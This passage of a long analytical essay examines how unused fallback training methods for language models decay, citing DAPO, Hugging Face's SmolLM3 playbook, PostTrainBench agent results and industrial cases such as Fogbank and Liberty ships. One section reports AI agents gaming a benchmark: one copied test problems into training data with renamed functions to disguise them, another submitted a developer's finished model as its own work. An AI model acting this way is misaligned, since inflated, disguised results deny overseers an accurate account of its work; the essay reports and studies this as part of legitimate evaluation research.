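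A recipe that fails only on newer base models also counts as falling behind, since the team could still repeat the old run. A newer base model can be better than its predecessor at some tasks and worse at others. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Pro base model answered 55.2% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 28.3% for the V3.2 base model, but its score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, was lower, at 59.2% against 63.9%. If a team had chosen fine-tuning data to repair the older model's weaknesses, some of that data would probably target the wrong skills in the newer one.

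The two losses need different remedies. A team could prevent decay by rerunning its old recipe every year on its old base model, but it would still fall further behind the frontier.

### The argument for a short shelf life

A method's shelf life is how long it keeps a stated level of readiness while nobody uses it. The argument for expecting a short shelf life has four premises, and evidence could count against each.

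1. *Large training runs need know-how that nobody has written down.* It would count against this if a team with no contact with the original developers took a published frontier recipe, ran it at full size and matched the published quality without long trial and error.
2. *People lose this know-how when they don't use it.* The contrary evidence would be a team that returned to a method after several years and matched its earlier result in about the same time.
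3. *Developers fit recipes to particular base models.* This would look doubtful if an unchanged recipe did about as well as a retuned one across several generations of base models.
4. *Success on small models doesn't guarantee success on large ones.* A record of forecasts from small runs, made before the large runs and usually right about which method would win, would count against this.
5. *Therefore an unused reserve is less ready than it looks.*

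DeepSeek published two techniques that stopped its pretraining runs from becoming unstable, but said it could not fully explain in theory why they worked. Developers can evidently write down a fix they don't fully understand, which counts slightly against the first premise, although a reader of the paper still wouldn't know when the fix stops applying.

*No Second Run* (2026) provides about half of the experiment needed to test the third premise. It fine-tuned six base models, of roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters, on the same 6 billion tokens of SFT data without RL. A full test would also fine-tune each model on a version of the data retuned for it. DeepSeek's experience is mild evidence against the premise. The company trained the V4 teachers by adapting its V3.2 pipeline and kept the RL settings close to those of its earlier work. But DeepSeek was using RL constantly, and its team was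 there to notice if the settings failed.

Refuting one premise does not refute the conclusion, because the premises support it separately. Lost know-how would make a method decay even if the method still suited new base models, and a poor fit to new base models would make it fall behind even if no know-how were lost. The premise about scale matters mainly for methods that nobody has run on a large model. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because it leaves open how much readiness is lost. If a team could restore that readiness within two weeks, a developer could reasonably ignore the problem.

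Most fallback methods are partly in use, so the argument's division of methods into used and unused is also too simple. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, describes post-training that combines SFT, on-policy distillation and RL. A team that works this way keeps practising much of what it would need under a restriction, including preparing data, evaluating models and running large clusters. It doesn't practise getting a good final model without a later RL stage to make up for weaknesses. The argument for a short shelf life applies most clearly to that narrower skill.

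### Two hard cases

Suppose a laboratory still has working code for an RL-free recipe, but the people who wrote it have left. New staff run it on the old base model and get the old score, but perhaps they can't change the recipe as its writers could. Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had dissolved, even if the program still ran and produced useful results. The problem becomes visible only when somebody asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently.

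Repeating an old run is too easy a test for decay. In a better test, the current team repeats the run with a modest change, such as longer documents or a different response format, and explains what goes wrong.

Naur went further and held that once a program's original team has dispersed, nobody can revive the program from its documents alone. He advised giving a new team the original problem to solve afresh, which he thought would cost no more and might cost less. His view, which would make archived training code worth very little as a reserve, is probably too pessimistic here. He argued from experience with a compiler and an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, whereas SFT and DPO have short, public loss functions that many engineers know. If the original team left, the laboratory would mostly lose the reasons for particular choices, such as why the team mixed the data as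 it did or stopped after six rounds. A new base model would force the laboratory to revisit those same choices.

The other hard case is a method that a team uses daily on small models but has never used on large ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, comes close. The developers trained the models of 32 and 36 billion parameters using SFT with no RL stage, but put the 375-billion-parameter flagship through RL and then SFT. Their method of SFT without RL hasn't decayed or fallen behind, because they never had a flagship trained that way. For the flagship's base model, it is still at the small-model step, however often they use it elsewhere. They have a head start because they have run SFT on the flagship and know the mechanics, but they don't know how good the flagship would be without RL, or what data could make up the difference.

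A method's success on small models can also depend on training data from a stronger model, which the strongest model in the world wouldn't have. The K2-Horizon developers generated their SFT data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, both from other developers. DeepSeek had earlier fine-tuned students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its much stronger RL-trained model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's report that these students did better than small models it trained directly with RL.

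## Unwritten know-how in large training runs

The argument that fallback methods have a short shelf life starts from the premise that a large training run depends on unwritten know-how as well as on what developers publish. This know-how would include how to choose and mix data, which learning rate suits which model, how to catch numerical faults, how to find the cause of a failure, and how to tell that a run has gone wrong while its charts still look normal. If the published material were enough, a laboratory could keep its fallback methods as a folder of papers and code.

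Two documents are good tests of the premise, because in each a team reports what it had to find out for itself after reading the published methods. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics problems. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) does the same for a small open model, from pretraining to finished assistant.

### From 30 points to 50

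DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 reported an experiment in which RL on final answers, applied directly to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, reached a score of 47 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. The DAPO team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, took the same base model and ran GRPO, the published algorithm, in its plain form. Its model scored 30. (Both scores are percentages of correct answers.) Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the team suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. It then changed its own training step by step:

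| Training | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Loosen the upper limit on each update | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | +1 |
| Use only questions with mixed results | 50 | +8 |

The first change was to leave answers cut off at the length limit out of the update. Training code normally marks these answers as wrong, so a sound argument loses reward just for being long. The team later added a milder penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

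In each update, GRPO normally stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20%. This has no effect on a token with a probability of 0.9, but it limits a token at 0.01 to 0.012. Rare alternatives therefore become more likely only slowly, and the model's answers to a question soon become nearly identical. The team raised the limit to 28%. Growing by the maximum each round, a token would take 13 rounds to climb from 0.01 to 0.1 under the old limit and 10 under the new one.

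GRPO averages the loss within each answer first and then across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Long, rambling answers therefore got too little correction. Changing to equal token weights corrected this. It added only one point but made training more stable.

The largest gain came from the choice of questions. If all attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, subtracting the group's average gives every attempt a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. As the model improves, it gets more questions right on every attempt. The team therefore kept sampling until every question in the batch had both right and wrong attempts. With this last change, the model scored 50 after half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

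The table shows that a team could run the published algorithm on the same base model and still finish 17 points below DeepSeek. It doesn't establish how much each change contributed, because the gains might have been different if the team had added the changes in another order. It also doesn't show what DeepSeek did, since the team passed DeepSeek's score with its own fixes.

The dates support the other side of the argument. *DAPO* appeared in March 2025, two months after the R1 paper, and its team released the code and data. An outside group had quickly made up the missing performance and published know-how that nobody had written down in January. This is close to the evidence that would count against the first premise, but the team needed a good deal of trial and error, and its 32-billion-parameter model was well below frontier scale even then.

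### What carries over to methods without RL

Everything in that table concerns RL, which a restriction would stop. The looser update limit and the penalty on the model's own long answers have no use in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the other changes have counterparts there. Developers still have to decide what to do with examples that exceed the length limit and how much the long ones should count. One dataset in Hugging Face's first SFT mixture had such long worked solutions that it made up 10.8% of the tokens but only 0.9% of the examples, so anyone who balanced the mixture by counting examples would have badly underestimated that dataset's share of the training text.

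Rejection sampling needs the same care over questions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly every time. The filter then accepts every attempt, and the developer fine-tunes the model on an unfiltered sample of its own output. On average this pushes the model in no direction at all, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The question uses compute and adds noise. A team that had recently run rejection sampling would know to drop such questions, but a team working from the textbook definition might not.

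Rejection sampling on mathematics also depends on the kind of answer checker used in DAPO, and a checker that misreads right answers would discard good training data. The DAPO team found it hard to write rules that could read every format of mathematical answer, so it had a language model rewrite its questions to have whole-number answers. If the original answer was $11-2\sqrt{6}$, the new question asks for $k+m+n$ where the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$, which gives 19. The team prepared about 17,000 questions this way.

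A plain, published version of SFT on a fixed dataset, or of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a fixed set of pairs, would probably fall less far short of an expert's version than plain GRPO did. *DAPO* attributes much of the difficulty to the loop in RL, where the model trains on its own output and a small difference in data or settings grows with each round. SFT and DPO on fixed data have no such loop. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling do, so the RL result is a better guide for them. These are inferences, and nobody seems to have published a similar step-by-step comparison for SFT or DPO at large scale.

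### A restart after a trillion tokens

Hugging Face's playbook describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 GPUs for nearly a month. The team had trained several earlier models and tested its main changes in runs of about 100 billion tokens, but four things still went wrong once the full run began.

Training speed collapsed within hours. The shared storage system could not hold the 24-terabyte dataset alongside other teams' files, so it kept evicting data that the run still needed. The team moved the data to disks inside each machine, but sharp drops in speed continued because the dataloader, the program that feeds text to the GPUs, built an index that grew with the number of training steps. The team swapped in the dataloader from its previous model, and the loss curve became noisy.

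Team members recognised the noise because they had found a similar bug in their own code a few years earlier. The replacement dataloader read each document's sequences in order, so one long, low-quality file of program code could fill a whole batch. The team shuffled the data and started again.

The last fault appeared only after about a trillion tokens. SmolLM3 was doing worse on benchmarks than the team's previous model, SmolLM2, had done at the same point, even though SmolLM2 was smaller, at 1.7 billion parameters, and had a poorer data mixture. The loss was falling normally. The team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two set-ups, which left tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer's parameters across several GPUs. Every GPU in a group had used the same random seed, which determines the starting values, so the parts of a layer began with correlated values.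 The team fixed this by changing one line of code, then discarded the trillion tokens of training and restarted.

The team found the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores. Some of that speed came from skill, such as knowing that a healthy loss curve proves little, but it also depended on records. The team had kept intermediate versions of SmolLM2 and their benchmark results, and without them nobody would have known how good a model should be after a trillion tokens. A laboratory that archived only the final code and settings of a fallback method would lack this baseline even if all its staff stayed.

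The episode is weaker evidence about forgetting than it first appears, because these people were in practice and still didn't foresee the faults. Hugging Face says that every run brings new surprises, even for a team that has trained a dozen models. Practice mostly helped them find each cause faster. Losing know-how about a fallback method would therefore probably lead to delays and wasted compute more often than to outright failure.

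*What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, reports that experiments and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run. A laboratory can skip most of these experiments if its recipe still fits. Otherwise, it has to repeat many of them, and it may not know which ones to repeat.

### The know-how in fine-tuning

SFT requires unwritten knowledge, despite its apparent simplicity, because it is hard to tell whether the training responses are good and whether the model has learned what they were meant to teach. For an earlier model, Hugging Face chose an SFT dataset that seemed excellent, but the data contained so much science that the resulting model answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations. The team had to build a dataset of ordinary small talk.

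A later bug in the team's data-processing code was harder to notice. It deleted the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, from every training example. Benchmark scores looked fine, and fixing the bug didn't change them. The team found the problem when they asked the model to play characters, such as a pirate, and it ignored the instruction. A team reviving an old SFT recipe could reproduce every archived score and still have a broken model, so it also needs people who know what to test by hand.

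Settings that work in pretraining can work poorly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In pretraining, developers usually pack several texts into one long sequence so that GPUs don't waste time on padding. In Hugging Face's SFT tests on a small dataset, packing made training three to five times faster, but it also put many more tokens into each update and so left fewer updates. The model got noticeably worse at following instructions.

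Written advice about data can fail too. Published research recommended making code 25% of pretraining data, partly because code seemed to help with reasoning in ordinary language. When the SmolLM3 team tried this, scores on English benchmarks fell significantly, so the team cut the share to 10%. In past projects, the team had also tried automated methods for choosing the data mixture, but these did no better than careful manual experiments.

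These mistakes were quick to find, however, because the first SFT experiments on SmolLM3 took between 30 and 90 minutes each on eight GPUs. A laboratory that had lost its knowledge of SFT could relearn much of it for a model of this size in days or weeks. Each trial on a frontier model takes far more compute, and some faults don't appear on small models. Hugging Face notes that sudden jumps in the loss become more common at scale and that nobody fully understands them.

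Unwritten know-how also gets written down over time. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall still maintains that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper, but he says so in the announcement of a lecture about those decisions. Foreman (2026) taught a similar session, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, at Argonne National Laboratory in August 2026, with an hour on keeping a run going. People write about and teach what they currently do, though, so there will probably be many more guides to pretraining and RL than to finishing a frontier model with SFT and DPO alone. Meta's Llama 3 paper remains the fullest account of that approach.

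### Software that few people run

Code can stop working even when nobody has forgotten anything. The dataloader that slowed SmolLM3 caused no trouble in short tests but failed when the number of steps grew about a hundredfold. The team had never used it for large-scale pretraining. An archived fallback method could contain several parts like this, whose faults go unnoticed because they pass every small check and nobody has run them at full length.

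The amount of code makes this more likely. Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, has 269,000 lines according to Hugging Face, more than the industrial monitoring system that made Naur pessimistic about reviving old programs. TorchTitan, a newer framework, has about 9,000. Few laboratories would want to maintain a private copy of Megatron-LM just for a fallback method. Hugging Face also advises against writing everything from scratch, because tiny errors in an RL algorithm can waste days of compute.

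So most teams rely on shared libraries, where the popular methods get the most testing. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests which methods those are. It let AI agents post-train small models however they chose, and then examined the training scripts. Agents learn their habits from public code, so their choices are a rough guide to what people use. Every agent relied mainly on SFT, many of them through the ready-made SFT class in TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library. Only one script used DPO, and none used KTO, another preference method.

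If that pattern holds more widely, thousands of users will report a fault in SFT code almost as soon as it appears, while a fault in a little-used preference method may go unnoticed through many updates. Maintainers also have less reason to keep such a method at all. A laboratory that relies on one as a fallback should assume it will have to maintain the code itself. DPO is safer than less common preference methods because its loss function is short and many published pipelines still include it.

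### What stays in daily practice

The main counterargument is that SFT and DPO share most of their code and infrastructure with pretraining. SFT uses the pretraining objective on different text. SFT and DPO both need the same clusters, storage, dataloaders, optimisers and methods of splitting a model across GPUs as pretraining does, so a developer that pretrains every day keeps them working. If the seed bug had arisen in a fallback run, the same code would very likely have caused it in pretraining first, and somebody would have fixed it there.

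DPO adds little beyond the need for the reference model's probability for each response, which the developer can compute once, before training starts. It doesn't need the systems that make RL hard to run, in which one group of GPUs generates attempts while another updates the model.

Most developers also practise SFT itself. According to Hugging Face, almost every effective post-training pipeline still starts with it. The know-how can therefore be divided roughly as follows:

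| Know-how | Where developers practise it | What could lie idle |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, storage, recovery from crashes | Pretraining | Almost nothing |
| Splitting models across GPUs, numerical stability | Pretraining and RL | Almost nothing |
| Learning rate, batch size, packing | Pretraining and short SFT stages | Settings for long SFT runs and for DPO at full size |
| Choosing example responses | SFT before RL | Data that teaches what RL now teaches |
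| Building preference pairs, filtering over several rounds | Some current pipelines | The whole skill, at developers that have stopped doing it |
| Judging the model | Every stage | Knowing how good a model can get without RL |

The lower rows matter most. A developer now chooses SFT data partly to give RL a good start, and the best starting model for RL may not be the best finished model. *DAPO* shows that RL learns from questions on which some attempts succeed and others fail, and that it stalls when the attempts become nearly identical. A model that will go through RL should therefore produce varied answers, while a model that will go straight to users should give its most reliable answer every time. A team that has spent three years preparing models for RL has practised SFT throughout, but has little experience of using it to produce a finished model.

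The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose a frontier model trained only with SFT does poorly on long programming tasks. The team has to decide whether the data are bad, there is a bug, or SFT can't do any better. The SmolLM3 team could answer a similar question because it had SmolLM2's results to compare with. A frontier team that hasn't recently trained a model without RL has no such results.

This reply also depends on pretraining continuing. If a restriction stopped all large training runs, the shared machinery would fall idle too. If pretraining continues, the idle skills are a small part of the total, held by perhaps a dozen people at any one laboratory. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. Such a small group is inexpensive to retain, but a laboratory could easily lose it. The experience of factories and weapons laboratories is the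 better guide to how fast the group's knowledge would fade.

### Can AI agents rebuild what people forget?

Forgotten know-how matters less if an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code for hours on its own, can work it out again. The agent could read the old papers and try variations until it recovers the missing details. PostTrainBench is the closest thing to a test of this. It was built because earlier benchmarks such as PaperBench covered narrower tasks like replicating published papers.

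In each run, an agent gets one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and one of seven tests. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, tool use, writing and health advice. The agent has ten hours on a single GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It must not train on the test questions or submit someone else's model. The results from all 28 combinations are combined into one weighted score.

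The weights have a convenient property. Rank and colleagues weight each test by the inverse of the gap between the base models' score $b_i$ and the score $o_i$ of the instruction-tuned versions that the models' own developers released. If an agent's models score $s_i$, and bars mark the weighted averages, then

$$\frac{\bar s-\bar b}{\bar o-\bar b} \;=\; \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{s_i-b_i}{o_i-b_i}.$$

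The left side, which anyone can work out from the published totals, is the average share of the gap that the agent closed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark, and the two sets together give this picture:

| Models | Weighted score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
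| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| Trained by TrainExplorer, with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Developers' own versions | 51.1 | 100% |

The second row is a reason to be cautious about the early scores. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt close a quarter of the gap without any training. The best agent in the original paper did only a little better than that. The newer agents have clearly improved more than formatting, using ten GPU-hours for each model where the developers used thousands.

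These results are directly relevant to fallback methods because nearly all the agents' training was SFT. A few Claude models added a round of GRPO after SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on a third of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3%. Most agents never changed method and instead rewrote their data and settings up to ten times. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether an agent can rebuild a working SFT recipe for a small model.

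In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was training a 4-billion-parameter model to program. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and began training on 203,000 examples. The job timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, then traced an error in the evaluation to a missing configuration file. It finished in 9 hours and 20 minutes, having raised the model's score on the programming test from 0% to 37.3%. A person who knew the hardware would have avoided starting with too much data, but the agent recovered from this mistake without help.

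Written knowledge helps agents more than the premise about unwritten know-how would suggest. TrainExplorer gives its agents a searchable library of more than 300 papers on data and training, and has them change one component at a time so that they can tell what caused each result. The smallest base model scored 37.8 with both features and 32.5 without the planning stage that draws on the library. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoTrainess* that post-training requires an agent not only to write code but also to plan, keep jobs stable and evaluate intermediate models, and their system supplies explicit procedures for this work. In TrainExplorer's comparison, AutoTrainess raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0 to 26.9, but about two thirds of that gain came from the tool-use test, and the score for writing fell.

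Results on pretraining are less encouraging, but also older. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents tried to speed up the training of GPT-2, a small model. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the improvement that people had achieved. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many practice tasks for training agents to do post-training. If that worked, some of a laboratory's know-how would be stored in a model's parameters and would remain when staff left.

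### What the agents leave to people

These results fall well short of demonstrating a fallback method at frontier scale. The total score measures an agent's broad post-training competence, as Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page says, but each run produces a model specialized for one test. The agents beat the developers' versions most clearly on tool use, where they could neglect every other skill. A laboratory under a restriction would need one model that does everything well, and much of the difficulty lies in combining skills without losing any.

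A single GPU also rules out most of the faults that troubled SmolLM3, such as GPUs sharing the same seed or 24 terabytes of data overloading the storage. This limitation matters less than it seems, because people practise that side of the work daily in pretraining. The benchmark comes closer to testing the skill that goes unpractised, which is choosing data and settings for SFT. The two replies therefore cover different gaps in a laboratory's knowledge, but neither covers how to judge whether a large, general model without RL is as good as it could be.

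The agents' conduct makes that judgement more important. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for cheating, and it flagged 12 of 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original paper. In one run, the agent copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, apparently to disguise them. Another agent, running Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to fine-tune its model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. A laboratory that had forgotten how good an SFT model should be would struggle to notice an inflated score, so the judges described above would need to be people, or AI systems that people had good reason to trust.

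Finally, much of these agents' ability comes from RL. If a rule stopped only new outcome-based RL, a laboratory could still use existing agents to rebuild its SFT recipe. But a restriction that followed a serious accident might also limit how long capable agents may run unsupervised, and rebuilding the recipe requires long unsupervised runs. The laboratory would then lose its substitute for human know-how when it needed the fallback.

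Even a rule that covers only training could be a problem for TrainExplorer, whose agents train candidate models, score them on the target test and keep the version that scores highest. This is not RL in the usual sense, because nobody rewards the model for its own attempts, but the final training data are selected because they raised a test score. Under the strictest wording, which forbids selecting training data by task outcome, a regulator could reasonably object. People who tune a recipe by hand also select by test score, but only over a few dozen trials. Agents could run thousands, and the more trials they run, the more the result depends on the particulars of the test.

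## How fast unused know-how faded in other industries

Factories have often slowed or stopped making a product and later resumed, which lets economists measure how costs changed in between. Governments have also had to restart production of weapons materials and submarines after long gaps. Fallback training methods pose a similar problem, because a small group knows how to do something and then has no reason to do it for years.

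### Measuring what a factory forgets

A factory usually makes a product more cheaply as it makes more of it. In the simplest model of this effect, the learning curve, unit cost depends on the total number of units made so far. That total can never fall, so a firm that closed its production line for ten years would resume at exactly its old cost. To allow for forgetting, economists replace the total with a stock of experience that shrinks a little each month:

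$$K(t) = \lambda K(t-1) + q(t-1).$$

Here $K(t)$ is the firm's experience at the start of month $t$, $q(t-1)$ is its output in the month before, and $\lambda$ is the share of experience it keeps from one month to the next. If $\lambda$ is 1, the firm loses none of its experience and $K$ is its total past output. While the line is idle, $q$ is zero, so after $n$ idle months the firm has $\lambda^n$ of its experience left.

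To turn lost experience into cost, suppose that each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by 20%. Cost is then proportional to $K^{-0.32}$. The table compares fast and slow forgetting, using illustrative values of $\lambda$:

| Idle months | Experience left, λ = 0.75 | Unit cost at restart | Experience left, λ = 0.95 | Unit cost at restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 1.7 times the old cost | 74% | 1.1 times |
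| 12 | 3% | 3.0 times | 54% | 1.2 times |
| 24 | 0.1% | 9.2 times | 29% | 1.5 times |

The figure of 9.2 is too high to take literally, because a firm that has forgotten everything pays no more than a beginner. But the result clearly depends heavily on $\lambda$. After a year's pause, the first firm is almost a beginner again, while the second pays about a fifth more per unit than before.

Researchers can't observe $\lambda$ or $K$ directly, so they pick a value of $\lambda$, compute $K$ month by month from the output records, and check how well it explains the firm's costs. They repeat this for other values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that fits best. Most of the information comes from periods when output fell. If a factory stops for six months and its next unit costs 10% more than its last, the plain learning curve fails to predict the increase, while a $\lambda$ of 0.95 fits well. But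 if the cost rose because a supplier had closed, the same calculation would wrongly count the rise as forgetting.

### Why the estimates disagree

The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that the United States built in the Second World War. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them over four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Because separate yards built nearly identical ships, the case is close to an experiment. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) used these yards to estimate forgetting and concluded that experience faded quickly.

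Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates. The rates may well be zero, which would mean a $\lambda$ of 1. The richer data let him control for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard switches to a different type of ship, each ship may take more hours for a while even though nobody has forgotten anything. An analysis that treats all ships as the same product will tend to count those extra hours as lost experience.

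The learning side of the model is also in doubt. Thompson's 1997 draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose substantially. The increase was strongly associated with more equipment per worker and with lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures. If these two factors explain much of the apparent learning, then $K$ partly measures something other than know-how, and so does any estimate of how fast $K$ shrinks.

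Aircraft provide better evidence of forgetting. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard studied production of the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner. His data contradicted the plain learning curve, which predicts that unit cost must fall as total output grows. A model in which experience depreciates fitted much better. He also found that only some of a firm's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. A firm could therefore lose useful experience by changing the product, even if production never stopped.

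*Is Forgetting a Problem*, from the Minneapolis Fed, describes a different study of the L-1011 that found little forgetting. Economists examined the costs of the L-1011 and the MD-80, another airliner, before and after a strike. Costs rose slightly around the strike and then quickly returned to their usual level. The economists attribute this to supervisors and managers taking workers' places on the line during a strike, so the organisation keeps its knowledge of production even if individual workers forget.

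These two findings are compatible. A strike is short, and the same people normally come back. During a longer slowdown, a firm may lay people off and later hire others who have never built the product. On this reading, the rate of forgetting depends much more on whether people stay than on how long they go without practice. That is encouraging for fallback methods, because if outcome-based RL were restricted after those methods had gone unused for years, some of the original team would still be working on related tasks.

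Applying a single $\lambda$ from this literature to model training would be a mistake. Estimates for the same Liberty shipyards differ on whether any forgetting occurred. Thompson's result doesn't settle the question for other industries, because *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) describes forgetting as empirically important in a variety of them.

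The comparison is also imperfect because these estimates describe factories that made hundreds or thousands of similar units. A laboratory might train one large model with its fallback method and then stop, so it would have no gains from repeated production to lose. It would mainly need to know how long it takes to get one good result after a gap, and individual cases of restarted production are more informative about that.

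### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead on American submarine-launched missiles. Its composition is secret, but outside experts believe it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, that sits between the warhead's two stages, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the production facility. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again.

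*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the original makers had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The plant was gone too, except for a small pilot facility that had made test quantities.

NNSA knew about these problems and had a sensible plan. It would build the new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot facility during construction, and look into a substitute material that was easier to make. It carried out each part badly. The new plant, Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, opened about a year after its target of March 2005. NNSA moved the pilot facility's funding to other warheads after 2003, though some work resumed in 2004. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could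 make Fogbank again, even though its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that past success could be repeated.

In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but the first refurbished warhead was still delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained the problem in its journal, in an account summarised by TWZ. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a modern plant for it. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead needed the old level of impurity to work as intended. The original team had never documented the impurity's role or tested for it. NNSA had to change the process to make the new material as impure as the old.

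This goes beyond the usual loss of know-how, because the first makers could not have recorded this fact or told anyone. They got the right material because their process happened to leave the impurity in. The new plant could have run into the same problem even if they had all still been at Y-12, although someone who remembered the old material might have noticed the difference sooner.

GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Solving the Fogbank production problems cost $22 million, and developing the substitute after all cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the assembly plant in Texas, ready for a year with nothing to assemble, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. Fixing Fogbank production therefore accounted for less than a third of the overrun, and cost less than keeping Pantex ready.

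The recovery time depends on when one starts counting. The first new warhead came eight years after the programme began, but NNSA spent much of that time building the plant. The plant opened in about March 2006, and NNSA was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, so relearning the process at full size took roughly two years. NNSA had originally allowed almost exactly that long for relearning, but it underestimated the time needed to build the plant. GAO similarly notes that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme.

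NNSA denies that it ever forgot how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says that it had to build a new production capability from scratch, which is always difficult for such a complex material, and that the retirement of experienced staff made this harder. It also says that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the original. This account is closer to the story of a lost recipe than it sounds, because a recipe is of limited use if following it gives the wrong material, and NNSA concedes that missing staff slowed the work.

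Both sides had reasons to prefer their version of the Fogbank story. Supporters of new warheads used it as evidence that the old ones could not be maintained forever, while disarmament groups played it down. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the problem only needed some priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at least as much blame on poor planning and management at NNSA. GAO's detailed chronology supports the Center's view. Better management would have given the engineers more time, but they would still have had to relearn the process.

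### A gap between submarines

Britain had a similar experience with nuclear submarines. It cut military spending after the Cold War, and a long gap opened between the end of its Vanguard programme and the start of the next one, Astute. In a 2011 study of Astute for the Ministry of Defence, the American research organisation RAND found that the country's skills in designing and building submarines had declined during the gap, which made the programme longer and more expensive.

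In earlier decades, Britain had started new submarines often enough for people to work on several in a row and train their successors. The gap interrupted both. The government was also cutting its own professional staff at the time and handed many of its responsibilities to private firms, which were poorly prepared for them. Britain therefore lost some of its ability both to build submarines and to supervise the work. The builders eventually got help from Electric Boat, an American submarine maker. A laboratory that had lost its fallback know-how might find it harder to get such help, because the people with that know-how would probably work for a competitor.

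Nobody had budgeted for relearning. RAND blames both the ministry and industry for greatly underestimating the effect of the gap, and considers this a worse mistake than allowing the gap. The ministry also wrongly expected three-dimensional design software to reduce the hours needed to design and build the submarine. A laboratory could make the same mistake by assuming that AI agents will rebuild whatever its staff forget. The evidence for agents is better than it was for the software, because agents have rebuilt fine-tuning recipes for small models, but there is no evidence yet that they can do this for a frontier model.

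Astute's delays and extra costs are hard to attribute to forgetting alone, because the new software, the transfer of responsibilities and the loss of skills all affected the programme at once. The programme is good evidence that a long gap can hurt a complex project, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate from this case.

### Can people uninvent a weapon?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) questioned the common belief that humanity can never lose the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store in documents and computer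 files. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so it spreads mainly through people.

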